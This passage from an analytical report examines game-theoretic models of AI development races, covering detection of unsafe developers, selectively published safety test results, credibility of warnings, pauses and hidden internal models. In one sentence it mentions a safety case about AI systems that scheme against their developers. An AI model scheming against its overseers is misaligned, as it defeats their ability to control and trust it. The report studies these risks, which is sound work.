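In the main settings, b is 4, c is 1, B is 10,000 and an unsafe team is one and a half times as fast as a safe one. If the race is so long that the final prize hardly matters and no unsafe team is found out, a safe team earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Before allowing for disaster, an unsafe team earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. Safety therefore spreads only if the risk of disaster exceeds 64%. With a 30% chance of being found out, average earnings across the two types of rival are 1.16 for a safe team and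 1.75 for an unsafe one, partly because a safe team takes the whole market in any round when its rival is exposed. Safety then spreads if the risk exceeds 34%.

The same payoffs give the lowest disaster risk at which safety spreads for other chances of detection, in a race of a million rounds and in one of 100:

| Chance of being found out each round | Long race | Short race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 78% |
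| 10% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 34% | 77% |
| 50% | Any risk | 77% |
| 100% | Any risk | 76% |

Detection discourages teams from cutting corners in a long race, but has almost no effect in a short one. By cutting corners, a team can finish 100 rounds' worth of work in 67 rounds and take the whole prize of 10,000 from a safe rival. Even if it were caught in every round, it would lose only about 160 in sales. Han and colleagues therefore leave detection out of their condition for short races. Safety spreads there if the disaster risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3k), or 78% when k is 1.5. The teams would be better off as a group if they were all safe whenever the risk exceeds 1 − 1/k, or 33%. Between 33% and 78%, they therefore cut corners even though it leaves them all worse off.

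Han and colleagues find that making the penalty last longer doesn't help in a short race either, even if an exposed team loses its sales in all later rounds. Exposure would matter only if it threatened the prize. Even a small chance of detection would then add up, since a 1% chance per round comes to about 49% over 67 rounds. A developer that expects to reach transformative AI within a couple of years may therefore care little about a scandal that drives away some customers, and much more about one that would take away its licence to operate or its access to processors.

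Han and colleagues conclude that strict monitoring can do harm in long races with little danger, because it makes teams pay for precautions that aren't worth their cost. But they measure welfare only by what the teams earn, and nobody outside the race suffers in their model, even in the version where teams share the damage from a disaster. If a technology could hurt the public, monitoring would become worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

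Some teams in the model are conditionally safe. They start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round, which is more forgiving than the grim trigger. They do better than unconditionally safe teams when exposure is unlikely and worse when it is likely, because a team that retaliates by cutting corners can also get caught. But in the model, a conditional team always knows what its rival did last round, even when customers don't. If rivals can't see each other's safety work, they can't use this strategy, and unsafe teams no longer face the threat of retaliation that restrains them.

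Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour was much less common than when every developer competed with every other. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of participants. By the same reasoning, making safety work visible to outsiders may matter most for the developers that others imitate.

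### What a passed test proves

Since rivals can't inspect safety spending, developers publish test results. A pass is evidence of careful work only to the extent that careless laboratories are less likely to pass. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful. If careful ones pass a test 95% of the time and careless ones 80%, a pass raises the chance that a laboratory is careful from 50% to 54%. With a harder test that careful laboratories pass 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, a pass raises the chance to 75%.

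The choice of test seems to matter a great deal, judging by published scores. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores models from nine developers on two sets of dangerous requests, with higher scores for safer behaviour. HarmBench contains direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, while SOSBench contains requests for specific, usable help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

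| Developer | HarmBench | SOSBench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 94.4 | 77.0 |
| OpenAI | 96.2 | 68.6 |
| xAI | 95.5 | 35.4 |
| Z.ai | 95.3 | 30.3 |
| Google | 97.2 | 24.6 |
| Alibaba | 85.7 | 21.4 |
| Meta | 59.4 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek | 50.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral | 18.8 | 0.0 |

Five developers score within three points of one another on HarmBench but are more than 50 points apart on SOSBench. Google ranks first on HarmBench and fifth on SOSBench. A reader who saw only the HarmBench scores would conclude that all five had done about equally well at preventing this kind of misuse. Neither score measures spending, since a developer could have achieved a high score cheaply or spent heavily without achieving one.

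When a developer chooses which results to publish, readers also have to guess what it left out. Suppose again that half of all laboratories are careful, and that each laboratory runs several comparable tests. A careful laboratory has a 90% chance of passing each test, and a careless one has a 50% chance, independently each time.

| What readers know | Chance that the laboratory is careful |
|---|---|
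| It ran one test and passed | 64% |
| It ran up to five tests and published one pass | 51% |
| It ran five tests and passed all of them | 95% |

In the middle row, a careless laboratory that runs all five tests has a 97% chance of getting at least one pass to publish, so a published pass is almost no evidence of care. The salesman with more data than the buyer can take in presents the same problem, but here nobody outside the laboratory knows how much data there is. A laboratory can prove much more with the same work if it names its five tests in advance and publishes every result.

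Developers have published little about how they decide which risks to look for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. On identifying risks, the median score was 16%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 32%. Nine of the 12 monitored two to four kinds of risk, but most companies didn't explain why they included those and left out others. No company published estimates of how likely or how severe its risk scenarios were. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 47%. The scores are based only on published documents. A company may do more in private, but its rivals can't give it credit for work they can't see.

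Even a laboratory that publishes everything can pass because the tests are weak. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a laboratory or auditor that wants to know the highest level of danger an AI system can reach. The tests can only find dangers the system is already capable of, so the worst one found is a lower bound. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they notice a system has crossed a danger threshold is

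1 − exp(−r × d),

where d is how far past the threshold the system is, and r is the sensitivity of the tests per level of danger.

With r at 1, a system one level past the threshold has a 37% chance of passing. With r at 0.2, it has an 82% chance, and developers will on average not detect the crossing until the system is five levels past it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han warn that competition makes this worse because it can leave too few resources for testing and stop developers from acting on good tests. A developer that invests little in severe tests will find fewer dangers, so a clean record may reflect low safety spending.

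Some safety tests also show rivals how capable a system is, as OpenAI's cyberattack tests of Astra did. Rivals can learn a lower bound on a model's abilities from a test of whether it could carry out an attack, but they learn little from a test of whether it refuses to help an attacker. A developer that reports that its model couldn't carry out the attack may be admitting that it is behind.

A leading developer may hide a dangerous test result to avoid showing a trailing developer what is possible, and a trailing developer may hide a reassuring one to avoid looking weak to investors. A developer can reveal less about a system's capabilities by reporting only whether it crossed a threshold, without the score, but readers then have less to check.

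### Warnings that rivals suspect

A developer that finds evidence of serious danger may want its rivals to act on it, but a rival that slows down loses ground to the developer that issued the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies this problem with two competing laboratories, each of which has its own early-warning system and sees only its own evidence. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

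The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its history, so changing the state takes more than maintaining it. In the trap, laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk threshold for acting too high to be useful. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.

Some invented numbers show how such a trap can arise. Suppose a safety project costs a laboratory 10 and prevents its system from causing a disaster that would cost it 100. A laboratory that does the project while its rival races on also loses 40 by falling behind, and one that races on while its rival does the project gains 5 by pulling ahead. If the risk of disaster is 30%, a laboratory's payoffs are:

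| Laboratory's choice | Rival does the project | Rival races on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the project | −10 | −50 |
| Races on | −25 | −30 |

Each laboratory would do the project if the other did, but neither will start alone. If both are already racing, neither stops until the risk exceeds 50%. Laboratories that are both being careful stay careful until the risk falls below 15%. A warning that puts the risk at 30% therefore won't stop two laboratories from racing, even if both believe it completely and both would gain 20 by acting on it together.

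A laboratory in this position has a reason to exaggerate. If it could persuade its rival that the risk was 60%, the rival would start the project, the laboratory would follow, and both would be better off. But a laboratory whose evidence indicates a risk of only 5% could make the same claim, then keep racing once the rival had started the project, and gain 5. The rival can't tell the two kinds of laboratory apart, so it discounts the warning.

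The paper's second result is that selectively disclosing evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in whatever evidence the laboratories share. A warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. The paper also examines whether current early-warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that a laboratory can't gain by misreporting. It offers a simplified way of scoring warnings, taken from a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI systems that scheme against their developers.

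Imperfect verification may be enough to deter false warnings, because a laboratory that lies risks being caught. Suppose that a laboratory gains 10 if a rival believes its false warning and loses 30 if the lie is exposed. It should then expect to lose by lying if the rival has more than a 25% chance of checking the evidence successfully. A rival with similar models and tests might well have that chance, but one that is a year behind and has no system capable of the behaviour in question might not. That rival also has the most reason to suspect that the front-runner wants to hold it back.

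Developers face this suspicion in practice too. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and argues that it wants regulation to sideline competitors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). When Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their warnings that summer, both had recently filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. The Stop AI movement also dismissed their safety commitments as empty words. A company that profits from looking powerful, and might profit from regulation, will have trouble convincing either side with evidence only it can see.

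A laboratory could make its warning more believable by visibly acting on it. In the invented example, a laboratory that puts the risk at 30% can commit to the safety project first. If its rival follows, the first laboratory gets −10 instead of −30. A laboratory that puts the risk at 5% would get −10 instead of −5, so it has no reason to bluff. The rival can therefore take the commitment as evidence of the danger, and a 30% risk is enough to make it follow because acting no longer puts it behind. The first laboratory still risks −50 if its rival doesn't follow. The rival also has to be able to see that the project is real, which is difficult when safety work is hidden.

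Some rivals may not respond to any evidence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan reaches a similar conclusion about "warning shots", limited disasters that many people expect would frighten governments into cooperating. Although nobody could dismiss such a disaster as a competitor's exaggeration, in Tan's model it changes little as long as the winner still takes nearly everything, and it speeds up the race if each side thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. A warning shot helps only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they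 cause.

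## When rivals learn late that a developer has stopped

A developer that believes its own warnings can stop advancing and let its rivals see that it has stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how far two firms advance before stopping when they have no agreement. They then ask what changes if each firm learns late that the other has stopped, or doubts that the other will ever stop.

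### How far the race goes when stopping is visible

Each firm's technology improves at the same steady pace until the firm stops, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or risk of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits.

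When a firm's rival has already stopped, advancing a little further raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but also exposes them to the hazard. The firm should stop when the hazard rises to equal that rate of growth.

In any equilibrium, this caps the more advanced technology at the first level where a firm would stop immediately if its rival were frozen at the same level. A firm at that level knows that if it stops, its rival will see this, find itself advancing alone, and stop too. The firm prefers that outcome to both firms continuing, so it stops. This backward induction argument also works with more than two firms.

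There is also a floor that the last firm still going always reaches, which is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never got started. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never lowers the percentage gain from advancing, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as it would have had without a rival.

In their "score contest", a firm with technology x, facing a rival with technology y, earns a profit proportional to

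exp(βx) × exp(γx) / (exp(γx) + exp(γy)).

The first part is a prize that grows with the firm's own technology at rate β. The rest is the firm's share, and γ measures how sharply a lead increases it. The hazard at level t is λ₀exp(κt). Let β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4.

When the firms are level, each has half the market, and advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of β + γ/2, or 0.8. The hazard reaches that rate at t = ln(4)/0.4, so the ceiling is about 3.47. When a firm's rival is stuck at zero, the rate is 0.3 + 1/(exp(t) + 1), which falls as the firm's market share approaches 100%. The hazard overtakes this rate at t ≈ 1.91, which is the floor.

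The two firms would choose a much lower level if they could bind themselves to stop together. When both advance, neither gains any share, so their profits grow at only 0.3, and the hazard reaches that at 1.01. The formulas give the chance of a disaster on the way to each level:

| Where the more advanced technology stops | Level | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best level for both firms if they could bind themselves | 1.01 | 22% |
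| Floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that perfect visibility doesn't by itself make a race safe. Without a binding agreement, a firm that saw its rival stop at 1.01 would continue alone to about 2.34. More intense rivalry (a higher γ) raises the ceiling, while a higher hazard lowers both the floor and the ceiling. The two can also be close together, at 0.51 and 0.59 for one set of numbers in a version where technology cuts costs and the firms compete on quantity.

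### Who stops first

Between the floor and the ceiling, the race can become a leader-follower game. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which one firm has the role of stopping first and picks its favourite stopping point, knowing how its rival will respond, while the rival waits. The first mover ends up as the laggard, because its rival stops later or at the same time.

With the numbers above, the designated firm gains nothing by moving first. If it stopped at 3.0, about 0.47 below the ceiling, its rival would continue to 3.26, only 0.21 below the ceiling. The designated firm would lose market share in exchange for a small reduction in risk, so it prefers to wait, and both firms stop together at 3.47.

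If γ is 2, the ceiling rises to 4.68, but the rival now stops short of it by about two thirds as much as the first firm does. The first firm does best to stop at about 3.92, and its rival then stops at about 4.17. The rival responds more strongly because its share rises quickly as it pulls ahead, which leaves it less to gain from going further.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium with immediate news, the firms either stop together exactly at the ceiling or stop at different points below it. They can't plan to stop together below it, because each would rather let the other stop and continue for a while. Without a binding agreement, firms can therefore stop below the ceiling only if one stops first, and that firm earns no more than the one that follows. As in the safety race between two laboratories, each would like the other to stop first.

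### Slow news

Now suppose that when a firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. The news is always accurate, but the rival doesn't learn when the firm stopped, and a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still advancing. During this detection lag, the firm that stopped loses profit to its rival, and the disaster can still happen.

Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how much the lag matters. If the model's unit of time is a year, a firm's profit grows at 50% a year as its own technology advances and shrinks at 25% a year as its rival's does. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year. The hazard is 1 per year, so if neither firm stops, disaster comes after a year on average. Because the hazard exceeds the 50% gain from advancing, both firms would stop immediately if each could learn instantly that the other had stopped.

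If both firms stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profits, and if both race forever, each gets 1.2. The model's formulas give these values when only one firm stops now and the other races until it hears:

| Average detection lag | Value to the firm that stops now | Value to the firm that races until it hears |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| One month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| One year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
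| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |

If the average lag is longer than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. An endless race is then an equilibrium, in which each firm races because the other does and disaster is certain. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so the endless race is not inevitable. If the lag is shorter than 15 years, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping.

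The threshold comes from the formula

critical news rate = (discount rate × own growth) / (hazard − own growth + loss to rival),

which here is (0.1 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 + 0.25), or one fifteenth per year. Stopping can be worthwhile with such slow news because survival is so valuable. At a lag of 15 years, the news has only about a 6% chance of reaching the rival before a disaster does. A firm that discounts the future at 100% a year, as one close to running out of money might, would need an average lag below 18 months.

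News of a complete halt at a large AI company would probably reach competitors within weeks or months, through its staff, customers and suppliers. A delay this short is unlikely on its own to trap patient firms in an endless race. A firm that has already stopped also gains from faster news, so it has a strong incentive to publicise the halt. Proving the halt is harder, because real announcements can be false, contrary to the model's assumption.

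The right-hand column of the table shows another problem, which is that at every lag a firm does better if its rival stops first. Past the ceiling, the race therefore becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will stop. This is shorter when news of a stop travels fast, because the firm that holds out gains only while its rival's stop remains undetected, but both firms lose value for as long as neither stops.

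Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag when news travels fast enough. In this example, their guarantee applies when the average lag is below about 20 days. It limits the expected overshoot to about five months for a lag of one week and about 15 days for a lag of one day. These are upper limits on the worst equilibrium, so the actual overshoot could be much shorter. The guarantee also requires that a rival's progress keeps reducing a firm's profit however long the race lasts, and that neither the hazard nor those losses grow without limit.

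### Doubt that the rival would ever stop

So far each firm has known that its rival would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be of a "crazy" type that never stops. In AI this could be a company whose leaders think the danger is imaginary, or a government that has decided it can't pause under any circumstances. Each firm knows its own type but not its rival's. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

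Two willing firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it hears. Each way requires a minimum of trust, which depends on the lag. With the same numbers as before, the thresholds are:

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 7% | 30% |
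| Two years | 9% | 17% |
| One year | 12% | 11% |
| One month | 52% | 5% |
| One week | 82% | 5% |

In the row for two years, every equilibrium is an endless race if trust is below 9%, even when both firms are willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together at the start or race forever, and neither will stop first to settle which. Above 17%, an endless race between two willing firms becomes unlikely. Its probability is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds, or about 4% if each firm thinks the other is 50% likely to be willing.

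When news that a developer has stopped travels faster, a firm needs less trust in its rival to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But stopping together requires more trust, because either firm can keep going past the agreed date until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Waiting for confirmation is dangerous when the news takes years to arrive, but a willing firm risks very little by waiting when it takes a week. Neither firm stops if both wait for the other's stop to be confirmed.

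Faster detection can therefore rule out stopping before it makes stopping possible again. Suppose each firm thinks there is a slightly more than 8% chance that the other is willing. If the average lag is longer than about 28 months, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it is between seven and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below seven months, stopping becomes possible again, but with one firm going first. When the lag is more than four years, the tempting deviation is to delay slightly, and the trust needed to stop together no longer depends on the lag.

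These thresholds are low because the hazard in the example is so high that a firm loses little by stopping. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm with weekly news would need 13% trust to stop first, instead of 5%. However fast the news arrives, a firm always needs some trust to stop first, because it gives up its profits for nothing if its rival never stops.

The difference between the last two columns matters when designing a pause. Good monitoring makes a simultaneous pause, the kind politicians and company leaders usually discuss, more fragile unless trust is already high. An agreement for one company to stop first and the other to follow by a set date would need much less trust, but it would still have to compensate the first company, or neither would volunteer.

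### When a firm can start again

The ceiling depends on stopping being permanent. But a developer that halts training normally keeps its staff, processors and unfinished model, so it can start again, as OpenAI did in August. A rival that sees such a stop learns only what the developer is doing that week.

Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their ceiling no longer applies if a firm can resume. Firms might race past it because each expects the other to start again. But the threat of resuming can also persuade both to stop far below the ceiling, perhaps even at the 1.01 they would choose together. A permanent stop rules this out, because a firm that can never restart cannot punish a rival that carries on. Fudenberg and Koh's model of the safety threshold, published two months later, lets firms pause and resume at any time.

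A firm's threat to restart development deters cheating only if the firm would carry it out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a monitored pause of up to 36 months, using a scenario in which cooperation throughout carries a 2.3% risk of disaster and a race from the start carries 80%. Racing is so dangerous at first that the front-runner would keep waiting even if a rival broke the agreement, so its threat is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the basic cost of monitoring, the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4, after which the countries no longer have enough reason to keep it.

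If a race carries a risk of 28% instead, the threat to restart it as punishment is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth less. The agreement can then last only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. These dates depend on one scenario's assumptions about safety research and computing power, but regardless of those assumptions, the threat is less believable when the race is more dangerous.

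The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the risk ends when both firms stop. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist at its peak after that point, as it might if using the technology were dangerous as well as developing it. Stopping then no longer removes the existing risk, so a firm weighs its profit growth only against the extra risk that further progress would add. In the score contest, with profits discounted at 10% a year, that comparison never favours stopping while the firms are level, and the ceiling disappears. A higher risk can therefore prolong the race, because firms that already face a severe permanent risk have less future profit to protect.

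In another extension, the hazard falls whenever a firm drops out. If each firm in the score contest contributed half of the hazard, the ceiling would rise from 3.47 to 5.20, because the remaining firm could continue for longer at the lower hazard.

### A dilemma that becomes a coordination problem

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to those who favour racing and rejects it, partly because racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the contest between states a "trust dilemma", in which both would prefer mutual restraint and could achieve it. It argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, building it would also invite attack by rivals and carry a severe risk of losing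 control.

A philosophy teacher's online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, puts the case in a small model. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. Building it safely is worth W to the winner, a disaster costs both sides D, and q is the chance of disaster if anyone builds. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, so it prefers to hold back when

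q > W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the critical risk is 10%. Above that level, the game is a stag hunt, or coordination game. An agreement to hold back then needs no enforcement in principle, and the hard part is verification and assurance.

The essay replies to commentators such as Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In the model, this is true only for someone who considers disaster no worse than winning is good. One reader objected that winning could be worth far more to an individual leader, who might otherwise die of old age before anyone developed the technology to prevent it. That would raise the critical risk.

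How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the critical risk, because a side that trusts its rival to hold back doesn't fear losing. But the worse losing would be, the more trust a side needs before it should hold back. Suppose that q is 20%, winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth -9. If losing is worth -1, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is worth -5, it needs to be 71% sure. The fear of being left behind, which is central to Tan's argument for racing, can therefore break an agreement even when both sides would prefer to keep it.

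Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that each description fits a different stage. While the risk is low relative to the gains from advancing, a firm prefers to continue even if its rival stops. Once the technology reaches the ceiling, a firm prefers to stop if its rival does, and the remaining obstacles are delay in learning that the rival has stopped and doubt about whether it has. In the score contest, both firms would gain by stopping together anywhere between 1.01 and 3.47, but neither would keep to an unenforced agreement. Amodei's concern about enforcement therefore applies throughout that range, over which the chance that a disaster has already happened rises from 22% to 78%.

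## Internal models that rivals see only at release

A company can slow down for a few months and then speed up again, and its rivals may notice neither change until it releases its next model. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can resume after a pause, unlike those in *Racing to Ruin*. The effect of hiding a model depends on how the firms would behave if nothing were hidden.

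### Racing, pacing and waiting for a laggard

The firms' top speed is set at 1, and the safety threshold rises at speed g. If g is 0.5, safety work keeps up with firms that go at half their top speed. A firm's profit grows at α times its own speed and shrinks at β times its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

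Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. In the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. In the pacing strategy, two level firms race until they reach the threshold, then advance at the same speed as the threshold. If they are slightly above it, they pause until the threshold catches up. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it draws level. The firm ahead may race a little further first, but then it slows down or pauses to let the other firm catch up. It gives up its lead because it expects the other firm to stay on the threshold with it afterwards.

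The firms will wait only for a limited time. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and its time periods have no fixed length. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.8 per period whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold. Their formulas then imply that two equally capable firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.05 above the threshold, which safety work covers in a tenth of a period. If they are further above it, they prefer to race. A leader at the threshold will let the laggard catch up only if its lead is below about 0.17. Pacing therefore has to begin before capabilities get far ahead of safety or one firm gets far ahead of the other.

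### Three levels of danger

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard". If the risk rises as firms move further above the threshold, this is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to them. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases for strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
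| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both speed up from g to 1. If the hazard is below this cutoff, each firm prefers a race to joint pacing and can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. For example, with a constant hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 periods of current profit and pacing is worth 0.4.

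The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by going at full speed when its rival will race regardless. If the hazard exceeds this cutoff, a front-runner at the threshold does better to stay there for a while, even though its rival is gaining on it.

Between the cutoffs, a firm's best speed depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a front-runner on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If the front-runner slows to the threshold's speed, the laggard catches up in 0.2 periods. If both then race, slowing first earns the front-runner 0.3396 periods of its starting profit, less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately, because it gave up its lead for a short period of safety.

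The same formulas give the other payoffs in this table, each in periods of that firm's own starting profit:

| What happens | Front-runner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both race throughout | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Front-runner slows, laggard catches up, both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| Front-runner slows, laggard catches up, both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both pace from the start and keep the gap | 0.400 | 0.400 |

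Slowing down is a good choice for the front-runner if the laggard will pace once it is level, but a mistake if the laggard will race. The laggard could do either after seeing the front-runner slow down. In the invented safety race between two laboratories, by contrast, a rival always slowed down a little when it saw the other laboratory commit to slowing down.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing over racing. But safety progress alone may not rule out racing. If the risk is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

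Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the past, which let firms sustain pacing with a grim trigger if both value pacing at least as much as racing. Sufficiently patient firms can sometimes do better than they would by pacing if they take turns racing above the threshold. That exposes both to disaster, so the equilibrium that benefits the firms most isn't always the safest.

### What a hidden lead is worth

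Suppose each firm keeps a new capability internal for a lag L before releasing a model that has it. Each firm sees its own progress immediately but its rival's only after that lag. Until then it can't respond to its rival's progress, so over any period shorter than L the firms are in effect moving simultaneously.

A firm that is supposed to be pacing can use this time to race in secret. By the time its rival sees the first sign, the firm has gained an extra lead of L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but it never catches up because both firms have the same top speed. If L is 0.35, the lead is 0.175, and until disaster strikes, the cheating firm's profits are 19% higher than in a level race.

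When the hazard λ is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating becomes

B(L) = (1 − exp(−kL))/k + exp(−kL)/(k + β(1 − g)), where k = r − α + βg + λ.

The first term covers the time before the rival finds out, and the second covers the open race that follows. Pacing survives if B(L) is no greater than the value of pacing, 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 0.4 in the example. The longest lag that meets this condition is L\*. Fudenberg and Koh don't give values for L\*, so the figures below were calculated for this report from their formula. The last two columns convert them into calendar time for two possible period lengths.

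| Hazard per period | Value of racing openly | Longest lag, L\* | If a period is one year | If a period is ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | None | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 1 month | 10.5 months |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 4 months | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 7 months | 6 years |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any | Any | Any |

Whether firms can see inside each other's laboratories matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms won't keep pacing however open they are. Above 1, a firm prefers to stay at the threshold with a pacing rival even if its cheating would never be detected. Within the range, firms can tolerate longer lags when racing is more dangerous, so secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

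When the hazard is in the middle range, the threat to race after discovering a cheat is credible. Whatever hidden progress the rival suspects, the profit it would lose by holding back outweighs the benefit of reduced danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a similar threat was not credible at first because a race was so dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms don't need a threat once the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

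But it is also a Nash equilibrium for both firms to race, at every lag and every hazard. The danger depends on the more capable firm, so if the firms start level, one that slows down alone loses profit without making anyone safer. Shortening the lag can make pacing possible, but each firm still has to expect the other to pace.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps through outside evaluators working inside the company. But one firm's openness isn't enough, because each firm's temptation to cheat depends on how late its rival would find out. A developer that reveals everything removes its own temptation, but a rival that hides its models for longer than L\* can still gain by racing in secret.

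### How long real models stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh cite the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as evidence that internal models are ahead of released ones. The METR report is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies used internally in February and March 2026. Fudenberg and Koh don't say how long the gap is, and it probably varies a good deal between models.

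OpenAI warned about Astra's cyberattack capability 27 days before releasing the model, so it had the model internally for at least that long before release. Rivals learned something about Astra from the warning, so they were uninformed for less time than they were without access. Developers that publish no warning leave no such dates, so this case can't show how long developers typically have a model before releasing it.

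Whether a lag of a few months is too long depends heavily on how long one of the model's periods lasts. If a period is a year, both firms' profits nearly triple every year in an open race, which might suit a young industry, but the firms value a dollar received a year from now at only five cents. If a period is ten years, profits grow by 10% a year in an open race and the firms discount the future at 30% a year. A lag of six months is then short enough at all three of the middle hazards. The model can't represent patient firms in a very fast-growing industry, because it requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate of profits in a joint race.

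The lag version also assumes that a model neither earns money nor poses a danger before release. The internal agents that METR assessed are a reason to doubt that unreleased models are harmless. Suppose a model is dangerous as soon as it exists but earns money only after release, and that pacing means keeping internal models on the threshold. A cheating firm would then bear the risk throughout the lag, before the model earned any money. With a hazard of 0.8 and a lag of 0.35, the value of cheating would fall from 0.40 to 0.30, well below the value of pacing. A longer lag would discourage cheating in this example, the opposite of Fudenberg and Koh's result.

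A company may also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Its secret lead could then grow faster than the formula allows for, which would make cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh's case for early disclosure is therefore strongest if most of the danger comes from wide use after release, or if internal models greatly speed up research.

### Laggards that gamble

In the pacing strategy, the laggard hurries while the front-runner waits. Stafford and colleagues help explain when letting a laggard catch up makes a race safer. In their preliminary draft, two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and each can see how much the other knows. There are three levels of knowledge, and at the third, a state can use the technology with no risk of disaster. Before that, it can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at the second level, use a weaker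 version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's utility by e, which represents the enmity between the two states and is less than 1.

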